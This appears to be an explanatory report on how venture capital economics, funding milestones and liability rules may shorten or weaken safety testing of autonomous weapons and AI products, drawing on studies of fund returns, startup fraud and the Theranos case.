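# Venture capital, speed and safety testing in autonomous weapons and AI companies

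## Venture funding, defense contracting and safety assurance

Venture capital is money that investors pool in a fund with a limited life and put into young companies in exchange for shares, expecting most of the companies to fail. For decades it went mainly to software, electronics and biotechnology. It now also pays for much of the work on autonomous weapons (drones, boats and aircraft that steer themselves and in some cases choose their own targets) and on the large AI models behind chatbots and coding agents. Until recently, almost all new American weapons came from established defense contractors such as Lockheed Martin and General Atomics, which earn most of their revenue from government contracts.

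Venture-funded companies and established defense contractors get their money on different terms, and both make products that can kill people if they malfunction. Venture funding may lead to less testing, or weaker testing, than the funding of established contractors does, because investors who need a very large return within about ten years have a reason to prefer an early launch to another year of trials. Whether companies act on that incentive is harder to establish, and it depends on how the funding works, what good testing consists of and who can stop a release.

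### How a venture fund works

Nearly all the money in a venture fund comes from limited partners, such as pension funds, university endowments, insurers and wealthy families, who take no part in choosing companies. The managers, or general partners, work for a venture firm such as Andreessen Horowitz or Founders Fund and often run several funds at once. They typically collect a yearly fee of about 2 percent of the money committed, plus about 20 percent of any profit. A fund is planned to last about ten years, though many run longer. The managers buy stakes in companies in the early years and try to sell them in the later ones.

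A venture fund gets cash back through an exit, which is either a stock market listing or a sale of the company. Until then, it mostly holds shares that it cannot easily sell. *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation* (Jeans and Wang, 2026) reports that SpaceX went public in June 2026 after years of private fundraising. For an example of a sale, Shield AI, which makes software that flies military aircraft, agreed in November 2026 to buy the radar company Echodyne. *Shield AI buys radar maker Echodyne for $5.3B at a $28.8B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Echodyne's owners will get $4.8 billion when the deal closes, which Shield AI expects in early 2027, and up to $500 million more if Echodyne hits performance targets.

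A hypothetical $100 million fund shows why a few companies matter so much. Fees of 2 percent a year for ten years take $20 million, leaving $80 million to invest, or $4 million in each of 20 companies. To triple their investors' money after taking 20 percent of the profit, the managers need exits worth $350 million. If 12 companies fail outright and six return only what the fund invested, those six bring in $24 million. The other two must then bring in $326 million between them, about 40 times what the fund invested in them.

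Trae Stephens, a co-founder of the weapons maker Anduril and a partner at Founders Fund, expects the same pattern in defense. In *The defense tech boom has become a bubble* (Garfinkle, 2026), he says that a space investor who missed SpaceX probably lost money and that there is no evidence that a new sector produces dozens of winners. He has a stake in one of the presumed winners, but the arithmetic above does not depend on that.

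Startups usually raise money through staged financing, in rounds (seed, Series A, Series B and so on) that each depend on what the company has achieved since the last. Anduril discussed an unusually explicit version in July 2026. Jeans and Wang reported that investors might have to commit to a second round within about a year, at a higher valuation that could depend on the company meeting certain financial benchmarks. Anduril said it had not decided anything. In other deals the milestone may be technical, such as a first flight, which makes the funding schedule hard to separate from the test schedule.

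Companies can also put off the exit. Anduril was founded in 2017 and is still private after almost the full planned life of a fund. In October 2026 it let current and former employees sell up to about $1.3 billion of their shares. Dina (2026), in *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*, reported that chief executive Brian Schimpf was in no rush to list, although co-founder Palmer Luckey wants to go public eventually. An employee share sale eases pressure from staff who want cash, but it does not help a fund near the end of its term unless the fund finds a private buyer for its stake.

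### Cost-plus and fixed-price contracts

Established contractors make their money from government contracts. Under a cost-plus contract, the government repays the contractor's allowable costs, including the cost of an extra month of testing, and adds a fee. Under a fixed-price contract, the government pays an agreed sum and the contractor absorbs any overrun, so an extra month of testing reduces its profit.

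At a startup that builds first and looks for a buyer afterwards, investors pay for the extra month. But startups also sign government contracts. According to *$200M drone boats for Operation Epic Fury* (2026), a note from the private research vendor Sacra, Saronic, a Texas maker of uncrewed boats, works on fixed-price contracts. Other startups use other transaction agreements, defense contracts, often for prototypes, that are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. Shield AI (2026) announced in October that the US Navy had added $150 million to one of these agreements, bringing total company and government funding for its X-BAT pilotless fighter jet to $400 million. In early November, the company's chief executive was still promising a first flight by the end of the year.

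### What safety assurance involves

Safety assurance is the testing, analysis and independent review that justify confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a drone that is safe enough to use over an empty desert may not be safe enough to use over a town.

A soldier might launch a small attack drone toward an area several kilometers away. Its software steers the drone, identifies vehicles in the camera image and requires the soldier's approval before diving on one. It could misidentify a tractor as a tank, continue after losing its radio link, or turn back toward the people who launched it.

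The developer's own tests come first. Engineers run the drone in simulation and on the bench, then fly it at a range they know, against targets they placed themselves. They are looking for faults to fix, so a crash at this stage can be worth the money if it reveals one. Saronic's 52-foot boat Mirage reached this stage in July 2026. It had gone from initial design to launch in under a year, as MarineLink's *52-ft. ASV 'Mirage' Splashes* (2026) reported. Trials began at the company's own site in Galveston with the next hull already on the production line. Building the second hull before testing the first saves months if the trials go well, but a serious flaw would have to be fixed in both hulls, which gives the company more reason to hope that any flaw is minor.

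Software verification checks whether code meets its specification. A reviewer takes a requirement, for example that a drone must abort if it loses contact for five seconds, and traces it to the code that implements it and to a test that would expose a mistake. Engineers repeat the old tests after each update because a fix in one place can break something elsewhere. The part that recognizes vehicles is harder to check because it is a trained neural network with no readable rule for what a tank looks like. Engineers therefore measure how often it errs on pictures that were not used in training. The measured error rate holds only for conditions that resemble those pictures.

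The drone then goes through operational testing, in which soldiers with ordinary training use it in realistic conditions. They fly it at night and in rain while someone jams the radio and satellite navigation. This can expose failures that no engineer thought to look for, such as a screen layout that leads a tired operator to approve the wrong target.

In an independent review, people whose pay and promotion do not depend on the schedule judge whether the evidence supports the intended use. In 1983, Congress created a Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, so that someone outside the program buying a weapon would assess its trials.

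The release gate is the point at which someone can stop a product from being sold, fielded or published. Without one, nobody has to act on test results. For a weapon, the decision normally rests with someone on the buyer's side, but for an AI model it rests mainly with the company that built it.

Schuler (2026), in *Saronic Wins Navy Production Contract for 180-Foot Autonomous Surface Vessel*, reported that the Navy awarded Saronic a production contract for its larger boat, the 180-foot Marauder, in September 2026 after an at-sea evaluation of more than 140 scenarios. The evaluation served as something like a gate to production, which shows that a venture-funded company can face a demanding buyer.

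If a system passes 140 independent test scenarios without a failure, that rules out, at the usual 95 percent confidence, a failure rate above about 2 percent. A system with a chance *p* of failing each trial has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of passing *n* independent trials, and setting that equal to 5 percent gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 flawless trials, and a major software update can invalidate some of those results. The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which test planners can only approximate. Engineers can partly address these problems with simulation and analysis, but rare failures are still expensive to look for, regardless of who owns the company.

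### The scale of venture money in defense

Published totals for defense venture funding in 2025 differ by a factor of almost three. *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports figures from two data companies. PitchBook put venture deals in defense technology at $49.1 billion, up from $27.2 billion in 2024. CB Insights put equity funding for defense startups at $17.9 billion, up from $7.3 billion. U.S. startups received $14.2 billion of the 2025 CB Insights total.

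PitchBook and CB Insights both count dual-use companies but classify them differently, which probably explains most of the gap between their figures. PitchBook includes even companies that sell mainly to civilian markets, if their products also have military applications. Both firms' figures show steep growth. Neither figure measures funding for autonomous weapons alone, because these companies also make other products.

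The rise continued into 2026. Garfinkle reported that PitchBook counted a record $19.8 billion across 262 deals in the first quarter, up from about $17 billion in the same quarter of 2025. *A Tale of Two Markets* (FitzGerald, 2026) reports that the 100 leading startups on a list kept by the Silicon Valley Defense Group have raised over $118 billion, but this total is cumulative and is not comparable with the annual figures.

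A few companies receive much of this money. Dina gives the latest valuation for Anduril, Shield AI's *Shield to acquire Echodyne in a transaction valued at $5.3 billion* (2026) gives the one for Shield AI, and Saronic (2026) gives its own.

| Company | Main products | Latest valuation | Deal behind the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril | Drones, missiles, battlefield software | About $90 billion (October 2026) | Employees selling existing shares |
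| Shield AI | Software that flies aircraft, surveillance drones | $28.8 billion (November 2026) | $2.5 billion of new equity and debt, conditional on the Echodyne purchase |
| Saronic | Uncrewed boats | $9.25 billion (March 2026) | $1.75 billion funding round |

All three companies' valuations have risen fast. Anduril was valued at $30.5 billion in June 2025 and Saronic at $4 billion that February, while Shield AI's valuation has more than doubled since March 2026. These valuations are the share price in one deal multiplied by the total number of shares, so they reflect what a few buyers expect. Anduril's current valuation is about 41 times its 2025 revenue of $2.2 billion. Lockheed Martin, which Jeans and Wang put at $130 billion in July, is valued at less than twice its annual sales of more than $70 billion. Unlike Lockheed, Anduril has to grow enormously to justify its valuation.

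### Mixed ownership

Many developers are neither venture-backed startups nor old contractors. Waymo, the self-driving car company, is a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet but has also taken money from outside investors since 2020. OpenAI has raised billions of dollars from Microsoft, and Anthropic has raised billions from Amazon and Google. Both have also raised money from venture funds. A technology group that sells computing power to an AI company, or builds that company's models into its own products, has reasons to invest that are unrelated to a venture fund's ten-year schedule.

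The weapons startups also have a mix of funders. Shield AI's new money includes $1 billion from funds of the investment group Blackstone and $500 million of debt from the bank JPMorgan, according to Stanciuc. Saronic's backers include Advent International, a private equity firm, and Franklin Templeton, which manages savings for the general public. A lender wants its interest paid on time and gains little if the company does very well, so it may view a risky launch differently than a venture fund would.

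Size does not separate venture-backed companies from established contractors either. Palantir, which sells software to militaries and businesses, had venture backing before it listed in 2020. It is worth over $400 billion, more than Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics combined, as FitzGerald pointed out. The established contractors also differ in ownership. Lockheed is publicly traded, while a family owns General Atomics, which makes the Reaper drone. When a study sorts companies into "venture-backed" and "other", readers may want to check where it put companies like these.

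### What a fair comparison needs

Raw accident counts are a poor measure of safety without data on exposure, meaning how much a product is used, in units, miles or flight hours. A company whose drones crash twice in 1,000 flight hours has a worse record than one whose drones crash 20 times in 40,000 hours, although the second company will probably get more news coverage for its crashes.

Defense startups and established contractors differ greatly in how much of their equipment is in use. The Pentagon commits over $450 billion a year to contracts, and the five largest contractors received 30 percent of that in 2024. FitzGerald compared this with the combined $4.3 billion in awards that the 100 leading startups won in 2025, about 1 percent of the annual total. Many of the startups' products are still prototypes, few of which reach production. Garfinkle noted that even some companies worth billions,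 including Shield AI, have no program of record, meaning their own line in the Pentagon's budget. Startups might therefore have few recorded accidents because few of their systems are in use. Contract spending is only a rough measure of use, though, since one fighter jet costs as much as a great many small drones.

The chance of detecting a failure has to be similar too. Suppose two companies each have 100 failures in the same number of flight hours. If outsiders learn of 90 at one company and 30 at the other, the more open company looks three times as dangerous. In defense, the direction of this bias is unclear. A private company testing on its own range can keep a crash quiet more easily than a contractor flying from a government base with government observers, but reporters follow famous startups closely. In combat, when a drone fails to return, its operators often cannot tell whether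 the enemy jammed it, shot it down or had nothing to do with it.

Finally, the products compared have to be similar in type and stage of development. An army buys cheap attack drones expecting to lose them, so their loss rate cannot be compared with that of a crewed aircraft. Prototypes fail more often than mature designs, and venture-funded companies have more prototypes. Even when products are closely matched, a higher failure rate among venture-backed companies could come from hurried testing or from the kind of project that venture investors choose. Venture funds look for companies that attempt something unproven, and unproven products fail more often whoever funds them. To separate the two explanations, a study needs evidence about the testing itself, or companies whose ownership changed while their products stayed much the same.

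## How a venture fund's payoffs put pressure on testing time

The way a venture fund earns its returns can lead a company to shorten its testing even if no investor asks it to. The fund's managers need a very large win before the fund's term ends, so they invest in rounds and look for signs of growth before each one. A company has to show those signs before its cash runs out, and testing uses up both time and cash. Researchers have measured how unevenly funds earn their returns and some of the effects of their deadlines, but the link between a shortage of time and weaker tests is mostly inferred.

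### From the fund to the test schedule

The law professors Broughman and Wansley (2023), in *Risk-Seeking Governance*, cite figures from an institution that had invested in many venture funds. About 6 percent of the investments produced about 60 percent of the returns. The best investment returned about 20 times its cost in a successful fund and about 70 times in the most successful funds. The most successful funds also had more losing investments than the others. Managers therefore have reason to prefer a company that might become enormous to one that will probably do fairly well. Their pay strengthens this preference, because they take a share of a fund's profits but do not repay its losses.

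A venture fund's success depends on how soon it earns its returns as well as how large they are. According to Aguirre (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Venture Capital*, a fund generally has to earn about 12 percent a year to count as successful, which means tripling its money in ten years. At that rate, if testing delays a $1 billion sale by six months, the price has to rise by about $58 million for the investors to do equally well, which can be far more than the testing itself costs.

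Barrot (2014), in *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms*, used investments by 3,435 funds between 1980 and 2010 to test whether a fund's deadline changes what its managers do. Compared with funds in their first three years, older funds chose companies that were, on average, 3.5 years older and had already raised half a funding round more. Corporate funds and "evergreen" funds, which generally have no fixed end date, showed no such pattern as they aged. This makes it more likely that the deadline was the cause.

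But Barrot measured which companies managers chose, not how they treated those companies afterwards. A manager who avoids slow companies late in a fund's life has less need to hurry the ones they choose. The pressure is probably greatest when a fund invested early and the product then took longer than expected.

Yao (2019), in *Dream Maker vs. Dream Taker*, studied disagreements among directors over when to sell American surgical-device startups founded between 1986 and 2014. As a venture fund nears its end, its representative on a startup's board may want to sell sooner than the other directors do. Yao found that these disagreements made bankruptcy and low-priced sales significantly more likely. The effect was weaker where the investors pushing to sell were experienced or where the board had independent directors who had founded several companies. Because the study measured what happened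 to the companies, it does not show whether their devices were any less safe.

Most companies feel pressure from the next funding round long before the fund nears its end. Broughman and Wansley write that a round usually provides enough cash for 12 to 24 months, which investors call the runway. The company and its investors agree on milestones to reach before the next round. Existing investors do not have to put in more money, and if they decline, other investors will wonder why.

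Berkenstock and Phillips, in *The Defense Tech Playbook*, a planning guide from the Hoover Institution at Stanford, set out what a defense hardware startup should have before each round:

| Before raising | The company should have | Total spent by then |
|---|---|---|
| Seed round | An idea and customer interviews | Under $1 million |
| Series A | A conceptual design and one or two customers who could place large orders | Under $5–10 million |
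| Series B | A prototype and three to five such customers | Under $20–45 million |
| Series C | Revenue from a "market-ready" product and a clear path to $100–300 million or more in signed contracts | Under $45–120 million |
| Growth round | A product it can manufacture and hundreds of millions of dollars in repeatable sales | Under $125–240 million |

None of these milestones is a reliability figure or a safety review. A market-ready product has presumably been through some testing, and a careful buyer will ask for more. But a founder who follows the guide raises money by showing customers and sales, so thorough testing helps with fundraising only if it brings those in.

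The Pentagon is also a slow customer. According to Berkenstock and Phillips, it takes more than four years to get from a military service seeing a use for a product to significant revenue, while startups raise money every one or two years. A company may therefore need several rounds before its first large contract, and it has to show investors progress in the meantime, such as a prototype award. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, makes about 100 prototype awards a year, averaging $2–5 million each, but only about 15 production awards, averaging $80–100 million each.

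A hypothetical drone startup has $30 million in the bank and spends $2 million a month, which gives it a runway of 15 months. In the ninth month, its engineers discover that the drone sometimes keeps flying after losing its radio link. A fix and new trials would take six months, and the money would run out just as they finished. The company could ask its investors for a bridge loan, probably on poor terms, or lay off staff. It could also run shorter trials, or hold a demonstration at a range where the radio link is reliable, which would probably help most in raising the next round of funding.

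Passing a test can itself be a milestone. The Navy evaluated Saronic's 180-foot Marauder at sea before awarding the production contract in September 2026, so good test results probably helped Saronic win it. How much the funding schedule cuts into testing depends heavily on what the buyer asks to see. It also depends on planning, and Berkenstock and Phillips advise founders to leave a substantial margin for delays and adjust their spending to match.

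### Why a cautious founder might gamble

In Broughman and Wansley's theory, investors want more risk than founders do and use their influence to persuade cautious founders to accept it. Founders have good reason to resist a risky plan, because an investor can spread money over 20 companies while a founder usually has most of their wealth and several years of work in one. The theory contradicts the standard academic account, which for decades held that investors supervise founders partly to keep them from taking too many risks.

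Broughman and Wansley illustrate this with a startup that needs $20 million and can follow either a cautious plan or a risky one. Each plan has four equally likely outcomes. Under the cautious plan, the company ends up worth $12 million, $20 million, $25 million or $75 million, an average of $33 million. Under the risky plan, it ends up worthless in two outcomes and worth $50 million or $150 million in the others, an average of $50 million. An investor with many such companies would choose the risky plan, but a founder with only one might not. They calculate that a moderately risk-averse founder who held the same kind of shares as the investors would choose the cautious plan.

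Investors usually hold preferred stock, however, which entitles them to get their money back before the founder receives anything. After they take their $20 million, both plans leave nothing in two cases. In the other cases, the cautious plan leaves $5 million or $55 million, and the risky plan leaves $30 million or $130 million. Caution no longer protects the founder, who gets nothing half the time under either plan.

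Preferred stock makes the gamble more attractive than caution, but it also makes the founder's position riskier. Broughman and Wansley argue that investors compensate founders for this risk with favors that are hard to write into a contract. If the company is doing well, they may let the founder sell some shares early. In the example, selling $2 million in shares early leaves the founder's average payout at $30 million but reduces the amount the founder would give up for a guaranteed payout from $17.25 million to $14.79 million. If the company struggles, the investors may leave the founder in charge. If it fails, they may arrange for a larger company to hire the team, or help the founder find another job.

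Investors do seem to have become more lenient. A study from the mid-1990s found that about 40 percent of founders who ran their companies had lost the job within 40 months. Among companies that first raised venture money between 2004 and 2014, the figure was about 15 percent within four years. Trae Stephens's firm, Founders Fund, has a policy of never replacing founders. These facts fit the theory, but they also fit the simpler explanation that investors were competing harder for good founders and offered them better terms. Broughman and Wansley accept that competition was part of the reason.

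They also acknowledge that they cannot observe what investors tell founders in private. Their evidence that investors push for risk comes mainly from investors' public advice and from patterns in how startups behave. They do not discuss product testing. Their risky plan has the higher average value, but skipping tests does not always raise average value. If a failure is likely before the investors can sell, even an investor who thinks only about money should want the tests.

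### Rapid scaling and the goals it displaces

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the venture firm Greylock, publicly recommends "blitzscaling", which means putting speed ahead of efficiency even when a company is unsure of its course. As Broughman and Wansley recount, Hoffman tells founders to release a first product that embarrasses them and to put off problems that do not threaten the company soon. A startup in a hurry might spend less on security and wait for things to break before it builds quality assurance tools. Hoffman had mostly software in mind and acknowledges that some fields, such as synthetic biology, need tighter control of risks.

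Broughman and Wansley describe one case in which an investor's private advice became public. Zenefits, a startup that sold insurance, planned to employ 20 sales representatives by the end of 2014. Lars Dalgaard, who sat on its board for Andreessen Horowitz, told the chief executive that the target should be five times higher. Zenefits knowingly let salespeople work without legally required licenses, including some who had failed the licensing exam. A company that has to hire five times as many people could plausibly become less careful about their licenses, though Dalgaard had not asked Zenefits to break the law and the higher target may not have caused the violations.

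Schwarz, in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling*, argues that venture investors are bringing these habits into defense. A startup has to show a higher valuation every 12 to 18 months, which encourages it to promise too much and to tolerate mistakes. When the product is a weapon, soldiers and civilians suffer the consequences of those mistakes. Schwarz also describes pressure on the buyer, since fund managers can lobby for a faster timetable if the Pentagon's does not suit them. Such lobbying could let venture money affect the release gate as well as the tests before it.

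Schwarz supports this with investment figures and public statements by investors and officials. In 2024 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, said at an event organized by Andreessen Horowitz that "moving fast and breaking things is necessary to win wars", though she made an exception for breaking the law or the Constitution. The article does not compare test programs, so it cannot show that venture-funded weapons get less testing. It also gives little weight to the harm that delay can cause, since an army that waits another year for a working drone may lose soldiers the drone would have saved.

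Aguirre looked more closely than the others at what happens inside companies. Over more than five years, Aguirre studied six firms with both social and commercial goals, conducted about 150 interviews and observed one firm at work for long periods. After taking venture money, all six firms shifted their attention toward growth and an eventual exit, and their social goals suffered.

One firm planned to sell fresh food in rich neighborhoods and use the profits to serve poor ones. After raising venture money, the founder dropped the poor neighborhoods. An employee had to abandon a project for children in low-income areas under a new rule that "if it's not profitable, we can't do it". Another firm, a maker of commercial kitchen software given the pseudonym Pantry Mate, laid off its head of sustainability even though one of its investors had raised concerns. The managers did not need an investor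 to demand the cut, because they believed they had to grow quickly and had few people to spare.

Buffer, which makes tools for managing social media accounts, took unusual steps to stay independent. It sold investors only about 6 percent of the company, gave them no board seat and chose a lead investor with a declared interest in social goals. It then became very profitable but grew too slowly for that investor. The founder eventually spent $3.3 million, about half of the company's cash, to buy out nearly all the venture investors.

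The study explains how companies can neglect a goal even when everyone involved supports it, and they could neglect safety testing in the same way. But all six firms had raised outside equity, so Aguirre could not compare them with similar firms that had not, and a small company short of cash may drop projects whoever owns it. None of the firms made weapons, and a drone company that abandons its tests may not survive the first accident, a greater risk than most companies take when they drop a social goal such as a charitable project. Companies should therefore be less likely to neglect safety testing than the goals Aguirre studied, at least where managers expect to suffer for a failure.

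### Who pays when an untested product fails

Managers may not expect to suffer much if their company causes harm. A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. Its victims can win in court, but they cannot collect more than the company owns, and shareholders normally lose only what they invested. Young companies are often judgment-proof because most of their value depends on their future prospects, which a serious accident can destroy.

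In an invented example, a startup is competing for a contract that would make it worth $1 billion. Without the contract it is worth nothing. It can run a six-month test campaign that costs $10 million, or it can skip the campaign and offer its product earlier, which raises its chance of winning from 20 to 30 percent. If it wins, an untested product has a 20 percent chance of failing seriously in the field, compared with 5 percent for a tested one. A serious failure destroys the company's value and does $2 billion of harm to other people.

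| | Skip the tests | Run the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning the contract | 30% | 20% |
| Chance of serious failure after winning | 20% | 5% |
| Expected value of the company | $240 million | $190 million |
| Cost of testing | $0 | $10 million |
| **Owners' expected gain** | **$240 million** | **$180 million** |
| Expected harm to others | $120 million | $20 million |
| **Gain minus harm** | **$120 million** | **$160 million** |

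The $240 million is a 30 percent chance of winning, times an 80 percent chance of avoiding a serious failure, times $1 billion. This figure already accounts for the owners losing the company if the product fails. They still do $60 million better by skipping the tests, because nobody can make them pay for the rest of the damage. When the harm to others is included, testing is $40 million better than skipping the tests.

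Whether skipping the tests is the better choice overall depends on how much harm a failure would do. For each dollar of that harm, skipping the tests adds 6 cents of expected harm and running them adds 1 cent. The 5-cent difference outweighs the owners' $60 million gain from skipping once the harm exceeds $1.2 billion. Below that, skipping the tests would be the better choice even if the owners had to pay for all the harm.

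The incentive to skip the tests also depends on how much the head start improves the owners' chance of winning. Owners who pay for none of the harm gain from skipping the tests if that raises their chance above 22.5 percent. When the harm is included, the chance would have to rise above 40 percent for there to be a net gain. Between those figures, the owners' interest conflicts with everyone else's.

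Suppose a rich defense contractor faces the same choice as the startup. A serious failure would cost it the $1 billion program, but it has enough other assets to pay the victims. If a court can make it pay the full $2 billion, it expects $120 million from skipping the tests and $160 million from running them, so it runs them. If the law shields it from such claims, as it sometimes does for military equipment, it expects $240 million from skipping the tests and $180 million from running them, the same as the startup, so it skips them. In this example, a company that can't be made to pay victims skips the tests regardless of who owns it.

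Venture funding matters more if the startup might run out of money. Suppose the six months of testing also create a one-in-four chance that the startup runs out of cash before its next funding round. Its expected gain from testing then falls from $180 million to $132.5 million. Even if its owners had to pay for all the harm, they would now expect slightly more from skipping the tests ($120 million) than from running them ($117.5 million). A contractor with plenty of cash would still run the tests if it had to pay for all the harm.

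The example leaves out the value to soldiers of getting the product earlier, and it assumes that six months of testing removes three-quarters of the risk, which is optimistic for rare faults. It also assumes that the owners care only about the average payoff. That may be roughly true of a fund with 20 companies, but many founders would worry more about losing everything.

### Forces that favor testing

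A company with more to lose has more reason to test. If the startup in the example had another business that a serious failure would destroy, its owners would choose the tests once that business was worth more than $1.2 billion, even if no court could make them pay anything. Anduril, valued at about $90 billion, would reach that point if it expected a failure to cost it about 1.3 percent of its value. A company with only a prototype has no such business to protect. If the example is a fair guide, the temptation to skip tests should be strongest in young companies and weaken as they succeed. No study discussed here has checked this for weapons makers.

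Reputation can have the same effect. Defense startups sell mainly to one government, and an officer who has seen a drone turn back toward its own side is unlikely to order more. Venture firms with stakes in several weapons companies also have a reason to prevent a scandal at any of them. But reputation protects people only if buyers hear about failures and can trace them to the maker, which is often impossible in combat.

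Money from investors without a fixed deadline should relieve some of the pressure, since Barrot found that fund age had no effect among such investors. Barrot also found that the deadline mattered less when technology shares had done unusually well, probably because companies were easier to sell. The defense boom may be having a similar effect now. A startup that has just raised far more than it needs can afford another six months of trials, but it will find that habit harder to keep when money is scarce again.

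Startups with closely involved investors sometimes move more slowly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does VC Activism Backfire in Startup Experimentation?*, followed drug projects at American biotech startups from 2000 to 2020. They gauged involvement by the size and concentration of an investor's portfolio, because investors with fewer companies can give each one more attention and were more likely to join its board. In an average quarter, 1.3 percent of projects advanced to the next phase of development. The chance was 0.58 percentage points higher where investors' portfolios were larger by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), a sign that those investors were less involved.

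Li and colleagues tested whether larger investors had simply picked better startups. They looked at venture firms whose backers included state pension funds that had adopted environmental goals. These firms cut back on energy companies and ended up with more concentrated portfolios, and the biotech startups they already owned then advanced more slowly. This supports the view that the investors' involvement caused the delay.

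The slowdown was concentrated in the early phases and in diseases where trials take longest. Projects with closely involved investors were more likely to end because the company had put another project first, but no more likely to end because the drug did not work. Li and colleagues think the investors were holding back projects that would not show results before their funds had to sell. In a separate check, they found that closer involvement by the lead investor sped up late-stage projects. Greater caution about safety therefore does not seem to explain the slowdown.

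Acerta Pharma, a startup with a promising drug for blood cancers, is one example of this pressure. Its founding chief executive wanted to test the drug against the most common adult leukemia, which meant comparing it with a rival drug already on the market and tracking patients' survival for years. The regulator required tests for any disease, but it required less for a rarer cancer, where the drug could get accelerated approval without such a comparison. The lead investor preferred the rarer cancer, and the company replaced the chief executive. The drug won approval for that cancer in 2017 and at first sold less than $100 million a year. It later succeeded in the longer leukemia trial as well, and by 2023 annual sales had reached $2.5 billion.

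## Founder control and honesty about what a product can do

A company short of time can cut its tests, or it can run them and misreport the results. Misreporting is worse for safety, because the people deciding whether to release the product then rely on false information. A company's funding terms can affect how much a founder gains by lying and whether anyone else can stop it. Most of the evidence comes from fraud lawsuits, which usually concern investors' losses rather than injuries. At Theranos, an American blood-testing startup, the same false claims reached both investors and patients.

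### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003. Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani joined in 2009 and later became its president. They claimed that the company's technology could run fast, accurate tests on a drop of blood from a finger prick. According to a federal appeals court's December 2025 opinion, now on file at the U.S. Supreme Court (2026), Theranos developed 300 tests for small samples, but only 12 ever ran on its own device, the Edison. It ran other tests on other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had modified. Employees testified that the Edison consistently failed quality-control checks and that Holmes and Balwani dismissed their warnings or shifted the blame.

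Theranos began testing customers at Walgreens pharmacies in the fall of 2013. That November, Balwani told Holmes that the company had $15 million in cash and was spending up to $2 million a week, so its cash would last about eight weeks. The company was selling new shares to investors at the time. The cash shortage cannot fully explain the scheme, though, because prosecutors dated its start to 2010.

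Investors checked some of what Holmes and Balwani told them, but mostly with evidence that Theranos supplied. They read reports, marked with the logos of Pfizer and other drug companies, that praised the technology. Holmes had added the logos herself, and none of the companies had validated the device. At demonstrations, visitors, including investors, gave blood and sat in a room with a Theranos device that appeared to be analyzing it. The device was actually running a program that did nothing, while staff secretly tested some of the samples on other companies' machines.

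A Pfizer representative testified that Theranos had given evasive answers to technical questions and that the two companies had no meaningful dealings after 2008. An investor who called Pfizer might have learned this. Claims about military use were harder to check, as they still are for drones in Ukraine. Several investors believed that the armed forces were using the device in the field, but General James Mattis, a former Theranos director, testified that they had never done so.

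Journalists exposed Theranos. Institutional Investor's *SEC Charges Theranos' Holmes and Balwani With Massive Fraud* credits the Wall Street Journal with uncovering doctored research and ignored quality-control tests. Federal inspectors made an unannounced visit to the company's laboratory in late 2015 and found "immediate jeopardy" to patients' health. Theranos eventually voided every patient result from the Edison. By then, one patient had received a false positive HIV test and another had received wrong results about her pregnancy.

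The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices fraud against investors, brought charges in 2018. According to the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018), Theranos had raised more than $700 million. Its executives claimed it would earn over $100 million in revenue in 2014, but it earned a little more than $100,000. A jury later convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges involving patients. A separate jury convicted Balwani on both sets of charges.

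Holmes held a majority of the shareholder votes through a special class of shares. Theranos is an imperfect example of venture funding, however, because much of the money it raised in 2013 and 2014 came from wealthy families and a hedge fund rather than from venture firms.

### Fraud suits after a stock market listing

*Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2025) collects 550 cases in which regulators, prosecutors or private parties accused American venture-backed startups or their founders of fraud. It covers companies founded in 2000 or later and excludes suits that courts dismissed. The researchers could not simply compare these startups with other private companies, because those companies disclose less about themselves and attract less attention.

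Instead, they compared companies that had recently listed on the stock market, which all face similar disclosure rules and scrutiny. They counted class actions, which are suits on behalf of everyone who bought shares during a period when the company was allegedly misleading them. They reasoned that if that period began within two years of the listing, the trouble probably reflected how the company was run while it was private.

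After adjustment for size and revenue growth, venture-backed companies were 4.8 percentage points more likely to face such a suit than other companies in the same industry that listed in the same year. The average likelihood for all the companies was about 8 percent. Dyck and colleagues split the sample by listing date and found a statistically significant gap only among companies that listed in the later years. The ranges in the table are calculated from their standard errors.

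| Year of listing | Companies | Gap in percentage points | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2023 | 1,705 | 4.8 | 2.4 to 7.1 |
| 2002–2012 | 500 | 3.8 | −1.9 to 9.5 |
| 2013–2023 | 1,205 | 4.9 | 1.8 to 8.1 |

Dyck and colleagues connect the later gap to founders' growing power over their investors. But the estimate for the early period is only about one point lower, and it comes from 500 companies. It is compatible with no gap and with a gap nearly twice as large as the later one. The data therefore do not show that the problem began after 2012.

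Dyck, Fang and colleagues (2026) put the overall gap at 4.4 points in a February 2026 revision of *Venture Fraud*, which covers 614 cases, including some dismissed suits. They also checked whether venture investors had simply picked companies that were more likely to commit fraud, using the amount of venture money invested in a company's home state around the time of its founding. That amount affects a company's chance of getting venture backing but should not affect its honesty. The gap remained. The check depends on that assumption, and it could also be skewed if states with a lot of venture money have more lawyers who bring these suits.

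### Board control, ownership and liquidation preferences

A startup's board hires and fires the chief executive and approves major decisions. Founders control the board if they and other executives hold more than half the seats, or exactly half when investors hold fewer. Dyck and colleagues studied which venture-backed startups go on to commit fraud, following each one year by year until a fraud began or the company closed, went public or was sold. Founders controlled the board about half the time in their data.

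Detected frauds were rare, with about six starting per 10,000 company-years. Among companies of similar age, valuation and total funding, the estimated rate was about ten per 10,000 lower where investors controlled the board than where founders did. This difference is larger than the average rate, which can happen in this kind of statistical model, but it makes the direction of the effect more believable than its size. Where founders and investors had equal numbers of seats, the difference from founder-controlled boards was too small to distinguish from chance.

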